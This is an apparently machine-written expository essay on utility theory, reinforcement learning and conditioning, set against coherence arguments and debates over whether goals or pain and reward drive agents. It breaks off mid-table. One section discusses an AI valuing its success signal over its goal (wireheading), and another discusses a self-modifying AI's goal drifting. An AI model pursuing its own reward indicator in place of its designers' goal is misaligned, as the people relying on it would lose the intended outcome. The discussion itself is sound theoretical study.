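# Utility Functions and Reward Signals as Accounts of What Motivates an Agent

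## What a utility function is, and what a reward signal is

Decision theory and reinforcement learning each offer a general account of what motivates an agent to do one thing rather than another. In decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, an agent has a utility function, which gives each outcome a number such that the agent prefers whichever option has the higher expected number. In reinforcement learning, a branch of computer science with roots in the psychology of animal learning, a learner receives a number called the reward after each action and changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Researchers apply both accounts to people, animals and machines, and they use the same words ("value", "goal", "preference") for different quantities.

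The dispute is over which account describes what motivates a real agent. Critics of the decision-theoretic account have long objected that animals learn from food and pain, that artificial learners learn from reward, and that neither has a utility function inside it. One reply is that goals are enough, because an agent that can represent and rank outcomes can act on the ranking without pain or pleasure. Others hold that reward and pain come first, and that an animal builds its goals from them. A more recent position is that reward trains an agent by strengthening some of its behaviour, but does not become the agent's goal.

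### Utility

The standard definition goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who published it in 1944. They started with preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is any option that leads to its outcomes with known probabilities, and they put four conditions (axioms) on those preferences. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* the four come to this:

- Completeness. Given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
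- Transitivity. If the agent likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, it likes C at least as much as A.
- Continuity. If A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence. If the agent likes B at least as much as A, it still does after someone mixes the same chance of a third thing into both.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a function u, from outcomes to real numbers, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. A lottery's expected utility is the sum of each possible outcome's utility times its probability.

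To see how utilities are assigned, suppose an agent prefers curry (A) to soup (B) and soup to dry bread (C). We can arbitrarily set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0. We then offer the agent a choice between soup for certain and a gamble that yields curry with some probability and bread otherwise, and raise the probability of curry until the agent is indifferent. If that happens at 60%, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. Since the agent is indifferent, u(B) = 0.6 too. This value also predicts choices about other gambles between curry and bread. The agent should choose the gamble over soup if the chance of curry is 70%, and soup if the chance is 50%.

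Only the relative spacing of the numbers is meaningful. If we multiply them all by 4 and add 1, curry has 5, bread 1 and soup 3.4. The gamble now comes to 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, which is still equal to soup, and every other choice also stays the same. The agent's preferences therefore fix the numbers only up to scale and zero point. Thoma points out in *Decision Theory* that which outcome has "twice as much" utility depends on which of the equally good functions we pick, but the ratios of differences are the same on all of them, so soup is always 60% of the way from bread to curry. Utility therefore has no natural zero with good things above it and bad things below, whereas pleasure and pain at least seem to have one.

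A ranking of outcomes, without lotteries, is enough for choosing between certainties, but not when the agent is unsure what will happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. If a dry walk without the umbrella scores 10, a dry walk with it 5, and a soaking 0, then taking the umbrella has an expected score of 5 and leaving it has 0.4 × 10 = 4. If the scores are instead 8, 4 and 2, the ranking is the same, but taking the umbrella has an expected score of 4 and leaving it has 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.4, so leaving it is now the better choice.

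Each axiom has critics. The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump, in which an agent prefers B to A, C to B and A to C. It will swap A for B, swap B for C, and then pay a little to swap C for A, so it ends up with A again but less money. Some theorists defend completeness with similar arguments about sure losses, but many philosophers think an agent may have no view about some pairs, so long as it could fill the gaps without breaking the other axioms. Continuity requires that an agent who prefers ten dollars to nothing, and nothing to death, accept some small enough risk of death for the chance of ten dollars. People take such a risk when they cross a road to pick up a dropped ten-dollar bill, even though the requirement sounds absurd in the abstract.

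Of the axioms, independence describes people's actual choices least well. In a version of a puzzle that the French economist Maurice Allais introduced in 1953, one of 100 numbered tickets decides the prize. People first choose between $2,400 for certain and a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last. Then they choose between $2,400 on 34 tickets and $2,500 on 33, with nothing on the rest. Many take the certain money in the first case and the $2,500 gamble in the second. If we set u($0) = 0, the first choice requires 0.34 × u($2,400) to be greater than 0.33 × u($2,500), and the second requires it to be smaller. No utility function over these dollar prizes can satisfy both requirements, so these people's choices have no von Neumann–Morgenstern representation, whatever mental process produced them.

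### Having a utility function and behaving as if one had it

The theorem describes an agent's choices, not what goes on in its head. If the agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, a utility function represents them, much as a parabola represents the path of a thrown ball without the ball computing anything. Several philosophers cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (Hampton, Zynda, and Meacham and Weisberg) go further. They argue that the same agent can be described either as maximising expected utility with coherent beliefs or as failing to maximise it with incoherent beliefs. Both descriptions fit the agent's choices, so we need something besides the choices to decide between them.

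Thoma divides decision theorists into realists, who take utility to be a psychological quantity that one could in principle measure, and constructivists, who take it to be only a convenient way of writing down preferences. The objection that animals have no utility function inside them therefore counts only against realism. A constructivist can agree that a rat's brain contains no utility function and still use one to describe the rat's preferences.

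The early utilitarians Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill were realists who thought of utility as pleasure and the absence of pain. If they had been right about what agents maximise, the two accounts of motivation would be nearly the same. Most modern realists instead think of utility as strength of desire. One reason Thoma gives is that if rationality meant maximising one's own expected pleasure, nobody could rationally give up some of their own pleasure to make someone else happy.

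Constructivism also has a drawback, because redescribing outcomes can remove an apparent inconsistency. Suppose an agent swaps apple for pear, pear for plum and plum for apple. If the first apple is described as "an apple when the alternative was a pear" and the second as "an apple when the alternative was a plum", these are two different outcomes and the cycle disappears. Some decision theorists conclude that the axioms constrain nothing without a rule about which outcomes may count as different. In the extreme case, a function that gives 1 to whatever the agent did and 0 to everything else fits any behaviour but predicts none of it. The claim that an agent maximises a utility function has empirical content only if someone specifies the outcomes in advance.

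A terminal goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake and not as a means. In decision theory, terminal goals belong in u, because u scores outcomes and an act is worth doing only for the outcomes it is likely to bring about.

### Reward

A reinforcement learning agent starts out not knowing what to do. Sutton and Barto, who wrote the standard textbook, trace their interest in the field to late 1979 and the ideas of A. Harry Klopf. Klopf thought that researchers had paid too much attention to systems that keep themselves in balance, as a thermostat does, and too little to systems that maximise something. Sutton and Barto took from him the idea of "a learning system that wants something". The field therefore started from a claim about motivation, in which "wants" is shorthand for adapting one's behaviour to get more of a signal.

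The formal set-up is a loop. At each time step the agent is in some state, meaning its situation as far as the problem describes it. It selects an action using its policy, the rule or network that turns what it observes into actions. Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the policy as π(s, a), the probability of action a in state s. The agent then receives a reward and enters a new state, and the loop repeats. Nobody tells the agent which action was correct, so it has to find out by trying, and an action may lead to reward only many steps later.

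For that reason the agent's task is to maximise the return, the sum of rewards from now on, and not the next reward alone. The most common version discounts later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on the third step adds 0.81 to the return. The value of a state, V(s), is the learner's estimate of the return it can expect from that state. A state can have a high value without giving any reward itself, as when a hungry dog finds the kitchen door open.

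Learning then consists of correcting V. On moving from state s to state s′ with reward r, the learner computes the reward prediction error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The first two terms are what the agent got plus what it now expects, and the last is what it expected a moment ago. The agent adds a fraction of the error to V(s), and this fraction is called the learning rate. In the simplest case, a cue comes on, a reward of 1 follows, and the trial ends, so V(s′) is zero. The following example uses a learning rate of 0.1 and a V(s) that starts at zero, with three rewarded trials and then one in which the experimenter withholds the reward.

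| Trial | Reward | Expectation before | Prediction error | Expectation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.271 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.271 | −0.271 | 0.244 |

If the rewards had continued, the expectation after n trials would have been 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which passes 0.9 on the 22nd trial. By then the learner has almost stopped learning, although it receives as much reward as on the first trial. The error can also be positive when there is no reward. Suppose a chime reliably predicts food, so its value is 1, and a light now starts to come on before it. At the step from light to chime, the reward is 0, V(chime) is 1 and V(light) is 0, so with γ = 0.9 the error is 0.9, and the light begins to acquire value from the chime. Reward and reward prediction error are therefore different signals. This difference matters when studying the brain,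 because many neuroscientists interpret dopamine as carrying the error.

Learners turn rewards into behaviour in different ways. A model-free learner chooses by stored action tendencies or values, without predicting where its actions lead. For example, a program might store the number 3 for going left and 1 for going right, and take the action with the larger number. It goes left and receives a reward of −4. With a learning rate of 0.5, the number for left falls to 3 + 0.5 × (−4 − 3) = −0.5, so next time the program goes right. A model-based learner uses a model of the world to predict the consequences of each action and picks the action whose consequences look best. Designers can also leave values out of the choice and adjust the policy directly, so that actions with good returns become more probable.

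Utility functions and reward signals both give an agent a number to maximise, but an agent can use a utility function to evaluate outcomes that have never happened. A reinforcement learner usually cannot do this with its reward. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* describes a kind of agent that cannot query the true reward function about hypothetical outcomes and must build its own predictor from the rewards it has received, much as people find out whether they like a film the second time by watching it again. Adding a constant to every outcome's utility changes no choice, whereas adding a constant to every reward can change the best policy. If a learner in a maze receives a reward of −1 per step until it gets out, adding 2 to every reward makes each step worth +1, and the best policy is then never to leave.

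### Conditioning

Psychologists were studying how animals learn from food and shock long before anyone wrote down the prediction-error formula. They call this learning conditioning, and it has two forms, Pavlovian and instrumental. In Pavlovian conditioning, an animal links a cue to an event. If a tone repeatedly precedes food, a dog comes to salivate at the tone, although the food arrives whatever the dog does. In instrumental conditioning, the animal links an action to its outcome. If pressing a lever brings food, a rat presses it more.

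Reinforcement learning can describe both Pavlovian and instrumental conditioning with little adjustment. *Learning to predict* treats Pavlovian conditioning as the problem of predicting reward and punishment, so the tone is a state whose value rises as in the table above. Instrumental conditioning adds a policy that changes with experience.

In psychology, reinforcement is any consequence that makes the behaviour before it more likely, and punishment is any consequence that makes it less likely. Either can add something or take something away. If a rat presses a lever more often because doing so switches off an electric shock, that is negative reinforcement, which people often confuse with punishment.

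These definitions refer only to effects on behaviour, so they risk being as empty as the utility function that fits anything. If food counts as a reinforcer because the rat pressed more, then "the rat pressed more because food reinforced it" is circular. As with utility functions, the solution is to commit to a prediction in advance. If food strengthens lever pressing, and the experimenter correctly predicts that it will also strengthen chain pulling, then calling food a reinforcer is informative.

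### Three things that "reward" and "pain" can mean

Psychologists use "reward" to mean an event, such as the arrival of food, while computer scientists use it to mean a number inside the learning problem. In ordinary speech it often means the pleasure. "Pain" can likewise mean the injury or shock, the signal that the nervous system sends in response, or the feeling of hurting. Much of the argument over motivation comes from switching between these meanings.

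The event and the signal are easy to tell apart in principle. In its teaching notes on reinforcement learning, the Gureckis Lab lists food, sex, drugs and music as primary reinforcers and says that specialised circuits in the brain assign a reward to them. Those circuits can respond to the wrong thing, such as saccharin, which tastes sweet but has no calories. A local anaesthetic stops the signal from a dentist's drill while the drilling continues, and an amputee can feel pain in a missing hand.

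Signal and feeling are harder to separate, because nobody has an agreed test for feeling in anything that cannot report it. The two-number program above received −4 and changed its behaviour, but few people would say it felt pain. Even in humans the match is uncertain. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* says only that felt pleasure has "a complicated relationship" with the brain's reward signal. The claim that no machine could be motivated without pain therefore depends on what "pain" means. If it means the feeling, the two-number program looks like a counterexample, at least to the part of the claim about learning to avoid things. If it means a negative number, the claim is far easier to defend, but it does not imply that the machine suffers.

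An aversive signal, such as pain in the second sense, makes an animal avoid or suppress what preceded it. A teaching signal is any signal that changes what a learner has stored, whether or not it stands for something good or bad. For example, a network that predicts the next frame of a video can correct itself using the difference between its prediction and the actual frame. That difference is a teaching signal, but it is neither rewarding nor painful.

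### Where the views part

That last distinction raises the question of what learning requires. If an animal can link a cue to an event only when the event is good or bad for it, then everything it knows depends on reward and pain. But if a mismatch between prediction and event is enough, an agent could learn how its world works without reward, and reward would have to be justified only by how well it explains motivation.

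The views also differ on what the brain's signals do. A burst of activity when food arrives might set how much the animal will want that food tomorrow, or it might reflect a preference that another process has already determined. Both accounts predict the same recordings in many experiments, so researchers have to intervene on the signal to tell them apart.

A third disagreement is mathematical, and concerns whether every goal that can be stated as a preference between outcomes can also be written as a reward for each step. If some goals cannot, utility and reward are not interchangeable even in theory. The three views also differ on whether to expect an artificial system trained on reward to pursue the reward, the task its designers had in mind, or something that merely coincided with both during training.

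## The view that goals move an agent and pain and pleasure are optional

Two arguments support the view that goals are enough to move an agent and that a designer could leave out pain and pleasure. The coherence argument is that any agent that avoids wasting what it wants will behave as if it had a utility function, however it works internally. The replacement argument is that reasoning about causes can do the jobs that pain and pleasure do in animals.

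### Money pumps

The coherence argument starts from the money pump. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a pizza example in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. A customer prefers pineapple pizza to mushroom, onion to pineapple, and mushroom to onion. The customer pays a cent to swap mushroom for pineapple, then swaps pineapple for onion and onion for mushroom, and ends up with the original pizza and one cent less.

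If the trader charges a cent for every swap, each round costs three cents. A customer with $3 can go round 100 times and will then have no money and the same mushroom slice. No utility function fits these preferences, because it would need u(pineapple) > u(mushroom), u(onion) > u(pineapple) and u(mushroom) > u(onion), which together make u(mushroom) greater than itself. A customer with a consistent ranking would refuse to pay for at least one of the three swaps, ending the loop.

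The customer has gone wrong by their own standards, since they would rather have the slice and the money than the slice alone. The argument works whether or not losing money feels bad, which is why it appeals to people who think pain and pleasure are optional.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro applied this reasoning to machines in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He claimed that a system can always represent its preferences by expected utility unless it has "vulnerabilities" that cause it to lose resources without benefit. A machine that can rewrite itself has a reason to remove them, so he expected self-improving machines to end up maximising expected utility.

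More broadly, Yudkowsky describes a family of results as "multiple spotlights all shining on the same core mathematical structure", and thinks no rival to expected utility has comparable support. *Coherence theorems*, an entry on the explanatory website Arbital, gives their general form: an agent's beliefs or behaviour must be consistent in some particular way, or the agent suffers some particular penalty.

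One objection is that the customer could foresee the loop and refuse the first swap. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson grants that foresight blocks the standard pump, but he constructs other pumps that work on agents who use foresight. The case against cyclic preferences is therefore fairly strong, though it is harder to say how much else follows from it.

### Does coherence imply having goals?

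The AI researcher Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, argues that very little does. He relies on the kind of function that fits any behaviour by giving 1 to whatever the agent does. For any policy, with h as the history of everything so far and a as an action, it is

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

A chess program and a creature that lies on the ground twitching each maximise their own version of this function perfectly. So learning that an agent maximises some utility function gives us no reason to think it pursues goals in the ordinary sense.

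Katja Grace disagrees with Shah's conclusion, but her *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) contains a good example of his point. A traveller pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. Like the pizza customer, the traveller ends up back at the start with less money, but this is not a money pump, because the traveller wanted the visit. The pizza customer might likewise want an afternoon of swapping slices, and the theorems do not rule that out.

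*Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed* accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound and offers a way to distinguish the chess program from the twitching creature. It calls a system goal-directed when describing its goals gives a shorter way to predict its behaviour. "It tries to checkmate you" predicts a great deal about thousands of games in a few words. The twitching creature's utility function has to list every twitch, so it is no shorter than a record of the behaviour. This test seems reasonable, and it makes goal-directedness something we can investigate. But a dog that has learned from food rewards to run to its bowl would also pass, so the test cannot settle whether goals or rewards caused the dog's behaviour.

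The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, attacks the argument at an earlier step. A strategy is dominated if some other available strategy is better in a respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Writers on AI safety often cite theorems showing that agents fall into dominated strategies unless they maximise expected utility. Thornley went through the theorems they cite and found none that establishes this:

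- The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem links a set of axioms to the existence of a utility function, and so do Savage's theorem and the Bolker–Jeffrey theorem. None of them mentions dominated strategies.
- Dutch book arguments, which show that certain agents will accept bets that guarantee a loss, constrain the agent's degrees of belief and not its preferences. Cox's theorem also concerns only beliefs.
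- The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes from the start that preferences are complete and transitive.

Thornley doubts the completeness assumption most. Suppose an agent has no preference between two pots of ten dollar bills. If we add a dollar to one pot, the agent takes that one, so it was indifferent between them. Now suppose it has no preference between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album. If we add a dollar to the egg, the agent may still have no preference. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and an agent with such a gap violates completeness even though it can pick one when it has to.

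The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump aimed at such agents. The agent can take the egg or move on. If it moves on, it can take the album or the egg minus a dollar. It may move on because it doesn't prefer the egg to the album, and it may then take the egg minus a dollar because it doesn't prefer the album to that. It then ends up with the egg minus a dollar when it could have had the egg.

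Thornley points out that the agent's preferences permit this result but do not force it. The agent can avoid it by adopting a policy of never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. After passing up the egg, it refuses the egg minus a dollar and takes the album.

The policy also never makes the agent choose against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the trades and its own later choices. Suppose the agent turns down A and must then choose between B and C. The policy rules out B because B is worse than A. This could conflict with the agent's preferences only if it preferred B to C. But then C would also be worse than A, and an agent that foresaw this would have taken A at the start.

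Gustafsson criticizes escaping money pumps by being resolute, which means sticking to an earlier plan regardless of what one now prefers. That criticism is strongest when the plan requires a choice the agent now dislikes, and Thornley's policy never requires such a choice. Thornley adds that Gustafsson's money-pump arguments for the transitivity of "at least as good as", for independence and for continuity all assume completeness. If he is right, a capable agent with gaps in its preferences can escape those pumps too.

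Shah disputed Thornley's claim that there are no coherence theorems, and offered a small one. Suppose an agent has a price for moving from any possible world to any other, and no closed loop of moves earns a trader a profit. If the agent would pay to move from world 1 to world 2, and pay again to move from world 2 to world 3, then it will not move from world 3 back to world 1 even for free. Otherwise the three moves would form a money pump. Thornley accepted the proof but replied that it rules out only cycles, which is much less than showing that the agent maximises expected utility. Shah himself noted that the proof also assumes completeness, because the agent has a price for every move. He agreed that no theorem fits Thornley's definition of a coherence theorem, but thought the definition odd. Their remaining disagreement was mostly about words and about how badly earlier writers had erred.

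This criticism counts against the claim that every capable agent maximises a utility function, but much less against the claim that goals are enough to motivate an agent. Someone who cannot rank the egg against the album still acts on preferences between outcomes, and Thornley's policy makes no more use of pain than expected utility theory does.

### Coherence as a pressure

Grace replies that Shah has shown only what is logically possible. Coherence might still make some kinds of behaviour more likely than others, even if it rules none out. She also points out that an agent is not coherent just because an observer can invent a utility function that fits its behaviour, since coherence depends on the preferences and beliefs the agent actually has.

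She illustrates the difference with two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is happy to sit there. In the other car, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. The two cars look the same from outside, but we expect the second couple to resolve the conflict eventually and drive off. Similarly, a twitching creature whose real preferences conflict with its twitching has a reason to change, even though its twitching maximizes some utility function.

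A more realistic case is her Assistant-Bot, which buys things for its owner. It agrees to a gym membership at $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes at $7, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. After the last two deals, the owner pays $1 a week more than at first and gets nothing for it, because the morning classes are now off limits. An observer could suppose that the bot enjoys agreeing to things, but if it wants its owner to have a good membership and to have money, and weighs these inconsistently from one deal to the next, it has a reason to change how it weighs them.

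Grace sees three ways this pressure could operate. The agent might notice the conflict and reform itself, its makers might fix it or select against it, or more coherent agents might outcompete it. The makers' influence is probably the most relevant to trained systems. If training scores a system on where it ends up, going round in circles lowers the score, so training will tend to remove the habit.

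Grace guesses that reform leaves agents close to where they started, only less conflicted, so it would probably produce an agent with recognisable goals rather than a coherent twitcher. She gives the example of a creature that is indifferent to buying red balls at any price from ten to fifteen blue ones. She thinks it is more likely to settle on a price of twelve than to develop a strong desire for one exact sequence of red and blue. It would then pursue balls more effectively, because it would no longer be working against itself.

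Thornley's policy casts some doubt on this example. The worry about a range of prices is that someone could sell the creature a red ball for fifteen blue ones and buy it back for ten. But if the range is a preferential gap, the creature can refuse to sell the ball for less than the fifteen it gave up. It then loses nothing and has no reason to narrow the range to a single price. The pressure seems real for cycles and for inconsistent weights like Assistant-Bot's, but weaker for gaps.

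Grace does not claim to know how strong the pressure is. She notes that it has evidently not made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years, since they still make inconsistent choices in Allais's puzzle. She also concedes that the coherence arguments do not obviously apply to a creature that has nothing like preferences and merely tends to behave in certain ways. They cannot refute the claim that a rat has only stored tendencies, because the arguments start from an agent that already prefers some outcomes to others.

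### Feedback as a subgoal

Coherence arguments also leave out how an agent learns from its mistakes, which most people would say is the job of pain. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a proposal for designing AI that benefits people, Yudkowsky (2001) tried to show that an AI could learn from its mistakes without pain. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he updated the part of the theory about what such an AI should aim at, but not the part about whether it needs pain.

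Yudkowsky separates several functions that human pain combines. Pain is negative feedback, which makes whatever mental event led to the harm less likely to happen again. It also signals damage, draws attention away from other things, and makes us look for ways to stop it. Yudkowsky thinks that an agent can perform each function without the others. In humans, pain may continue even when there is nothing useful to learn from it and no way to escape.

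His example is an AI that wants to cross a room, gets distracted and slips on a banana peel. It can work out that the distraction delayed it and may do so again, so it gives more weight to the mental routines that were prompting it to look at the floor and less to the ones that distracted it. If it has broken a toe, it can reason that walking on the fracture will worsen the injury and make it harder to cross other rooms, so it keeps its weight off the toe and arranges a repair. In both cases the AI adjusts itself because doing so serves the goal it already had.

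Yudkowsky argues that such deliberate feedback could be more precise than pain. After solving a problem, the AI could work on the routines that would have benefited most from a small improvement, including some that nearly worked. He says pain still exists because automatic feedback evolved before general intelligence, and replacing it would have taken too many simultaneous mutations.

However, the proposal requires the AI to know which of its own routines caused the fall, whereas an animal can learn from pain without such knowledge. Yudkowsky accepts that automatic feedback is enormously useful to an unintelligent organism. His claim about deliberate feedback therefore applies only to agents that can already reason about themselves.

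### The AI that tries to make thunder

Yudkowsky argues that in simpler systems, Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, can do most of what pain and pleasure do. In the design he assumes, desirability passes from effects back to their causes. If an outcome is desirable and the AI believes an action causes it, the action becomes desirable in proportion to the AI's confidence. Believing only that the two occur together does not make the action desirable.

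He imagines an AI in a dark room with a camera, a microphone and a monitor whose brightness it controls. For some reason it wants to make a loud noise. During a thunderstorm it observes that a swell of sound often follows a flash of light within thirty seconds, and that the sound comes sooner and is louder after brighter flashes. It also knows that lighting up its monitor makes the camera register a flash. It does not know that lightning produces both the light and the sound, so it considers trying to cause thunder by flashing the monitor.

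The AI is 80% confident that flashes cause noise. If they do, a flash leads to noise 95% of the time. A loud noise has a desirability of 100, and flashing the monitor has a desirability of −1. The expected desirability of flashing is therefore 0.8 × 0.95 × 100 − 1 = 75.

The calculation needs a small correction because real lightning has a 1% chance of striking at that moment anyway. Doing nothing therefore has an expected value of 0.01 × 0.95 × 100 = 0.95. The same chance raises the expected value of flashing by only 0.19, because it matters only in the 20% of cases where the hypothesis is false. The advantage of flashing over doing nothing is 76.19 − 1 − 0.95 = 74.24, so the AI flashes the monitor.

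No thunder follows. We can work out what the AI should now believe by imagining 100 possible worlds. In 76 of them the hypothesis is true and there is a noise. In 4 it is true but there is no noise, and in the remaining 20 it is false and there is no noise. Since the AI heard nothing, it is in one of the 24 silent worlds, and the hypothesis is true in only 4 of those. Its confidence drops from 80% to 4/24, or about 17%. Flashing again is still worthwhile, but a second silence cuts the confidence to about 1%.

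| Failed flashes | Confidence that flashes cause noise | Advantage of flashing over doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 74.24 |
| 1 | 16.7% | 14.68 |
| 2 | 0.99% | −0.07 |

After the second failure, the AI stops flashing because it is no longer worthwhile. The AI has no analogue of pain or frustration, yet it has given up a useless action, as we would expect negative feedback to make it do.

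The AI also gives up after only two failures. It expected the flash to work 95% of the time if it worked at all, so each silence is strong evidence that it doesn't work. A model-free learner with a learning rate of 0.1 that begins by valuing the flash at 76 would need 42 failures, because each silence reduces that value by only a tenth and the learner continues until the value falls below the 1 subtracted for each flash.

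The same rule makes an agent persistent if its expectations are different. Yudkowsky considers an AI whose programmers have told it that curiosity leads to a very valuable discovery about once in a thousand tries. If the AI starts out 98% confident of this, 1,694 failures in a row reduce its confidence to 90%, and 8,483 reduce it to 1%. An agent can therefore keep exploring for a long time without a separate drive to explore, if it believes that exploring rarely succeeds but is very valuable when it does.

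Yudkowsky contrasts his design with one in which desirability spreads by mere association. Such a system would come to value flashes because they accompany thunder, and would keep flashing its monitor even though no noise followed. A reinforcement learner would not do this for long, because each missing noise would produce a negative prediction error and lower the value of flashing. The example shows that his design improves on crude association, but it shows at most that an agent with a good model can learn from fewer failures than a reinforcement learner.

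Still, the arithmetic shows that an agent can learn without pain which means work. The AI can learn from the silence without registering it as bad. Yudkowsky calls the effect "Bayesian negative reinforcement", so a critic could call it pain, but only in a sense that implies neither a feeling nor a separate aversive signal.

The example also assumes a good deal. The AI begins with a prior confidence of 80% and a model of the world in which flashes, noises and its own monitor are already distinct things that may cause one another. Above all, a loud noise has a desirability of 100 from the start. After two silences this number is the same, and only the AI's beliefs about how to get noise have changed.

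In a footnote, Yudkowsky declines to explain the 100, except to suggest that a programmer may have set it as an intellectual challenge. He also says the desirable thing might be either the microphone reading or some event in the world closely tied to it. If it is the reading, the AI's goal is hard to distinguish from a reward signal. So the example describes how an agent could learn about means without pain, but not how an agent without a programmer would come to want anything.

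Ben Goertzel, who was then building an AI system called Novamente, had a related worry that a supplied goal might not last. In Yudkowsky's full design, every other goal derives from one top goal, Friendliness, so the AI should change itself only in ways that serve Friendliness. In *Novamente goal system*, Goertzel (2002) imagined that one such change slightly damages the AI's ability to judge what is friendly. The AI would then use this worse judgement to guide its next change, and the errors could accumulate. His tentative remedy was to keep the AI in regular contact with people who would reinforce the original meaning of Friendliness, which would bring back feedback, now applied to the goal itself. In an essay two months later, Goertzel (2002) called such failures extremely likely and took Yudkowsky to think them fairly unlikely. He admitted that nobody had the theory needed to calculate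 the probability.

### Does the sign of success become the goal?

One objection would defeat this approach if it were correct. Any goal-seeking system needs some way to register that it has reached its goal. The objection is that the system will come to care more about the code that reports success than about the success itself, which makes that report its real goal. Every agent would then be seeking pleasure, whatever goal its designers had specified.

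Yudkowsky gives three answers. The first is that the indicator can be an ordinary thought that the goal has been reached, and need not be an automatic signal like pleasure. The second is that the objection proves too much. If the AI switched from its goal to a counter that records how many goals it has achieved, then by the same logic it should switch from the counter to its belief about the counter, and there is no obvious place for this to stop.

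Yudkowsky's last answer depends on how an agent evaluates the future. Pleasure and pain influence a decision through anticipation, because the feeling itself arrives after the agent has chosen. When the AI imagines a future in which its goal system has broken down and it is full of pleasure, it judges that future by how well it fulfils the AI's current goals. Those goals are about something other than pleasure, so the AI sees the breakdown as a fault to prevent.

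The regress is less damaging to the objection than it looks, because a system could stop at whichever quantity its decision procedure actually uses and have no reason to move to the next one. The answer about anticipation is better, and it shows that an agent need not care about the indicator. But it works only for an agent that scores possible futures by its present goals. If an agent instead chooses whatever it predicts will produce the most reward, it will score the broken goal system very highly and have no other standard for judging it broken.

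## The view that reward and pain signals come first

Yudkowsky's thunder-making AI needed a programmer to give loud noises a desirability of 100. People who hold that reward and pain come first object that the claim that goals are enough doesn't explain where animals, which have no programmer, get their goals. They think a newborn animal's nervous system registers a few events, such as milk or a burn, as good or bad, and the animal comes to want other things because they led to the good events or prevented the bad ones. On this view, an animal learns its goals rather than starting with a ranking of outcomes, and an agent without reward or pain would have no basis for forming goals.

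### From Bentham to Turing

Jeremy Bentham opened his 1789 book on morals and legislation by calling pain and pleasure the "two sovereign masters" of mankind. He was writing about feelings and did not explain how a past pleasure changes a later action.

In the 1890s, the American psychologist Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in boxes that opened when the cat pulled a loop or stepped on a pedal. A cat would claw and bite at everything until it made the right movement by accident. Over repeated trials, it made fewer useless movements and escaped sooner. The improvement was gradual, whereas a cat that had suddenly understood how to open the box should have improved all at once.

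According to Thorndike's law of effect, when satisfaction follows a response, the response's connection to the situation strengthens, making the response more likely to recur there. When discomfort follows, the connection weakens. Thorndike avoided guessing at an animal's feelings by defining a satisfying state as one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to keep. Because the connection is between the situation and the response, a cat that has learned to pull the loop that opens its box need not expect any outcome when it pulls, unlike an agent in decision theory. Thorndike later gave up much of the law's claim about discomfort, because in his experiments punishment weakened connections far less than reward strengthened them.

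Alan Turing designed a machine on similar lines in a 1948 report called *Intelligent Machinery*. The machine has a table of instructions with many blanks, and separate inputs for pleasure and pain. When it reaches a blank, it picks an action at random and enters it tentatively. A pain signal erases all the tentative entries, and a pleasure signal makes them permanent. Turing returned to the idea in his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* and pointed out that reward and punishment in this sense do not assume that the machine has feelings.

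Turing wrote in the same paper that punishments and rewards "can at best be a part of the teaching process". If a teacher has no other way to communicate, he argued, the pupil gets at most one yes-or-no answer's worth of information from each reward or punishment. Identifying a line of 20 words, each from a vocabulary of 1,000, takes about 200 such answers, even with the best possible questions. Turing remarked that a child who had to learn a poem this way, with a blow for every "no", would end up very sore. He concluded that the pupil also needs "unemotional" channels, such as a language in which the teacher can give instructions.

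### What dopamine neurons do

The best-known biological evidence for the view comes from a 1997 paper by Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague. Schultz had recorded single neurons in the midbrains of monkeys. These neurons release dopamine, a chemical messenger, and they behaved differently in three situations:

- When a drop of juice arrived unexpectedly, the neurons fired a short burst.
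- Once the monkey had learned that a cue came before the juice, they fired at the cue and did not respond to the juice.
- When the cue appeared but the juice did not follow, they fired at the cue and then fell below their usual rate at the moment when the juice was due.

If the neurons signalled juice or the pleasure of drinking it, they should have kept firing when the monkey drank juice it expected. The reward prediction error, δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s), fits all three cases. Suppose the juice is worth 1, a fully learned cue has a value of 1, and γ is 1 to keep the sums simple.

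| Event | r | V(s′) | V(s) | δ | Firing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected juice | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | Burst |
| Learned cue appears | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 | Burst |
| Expected juice arrives | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No change |
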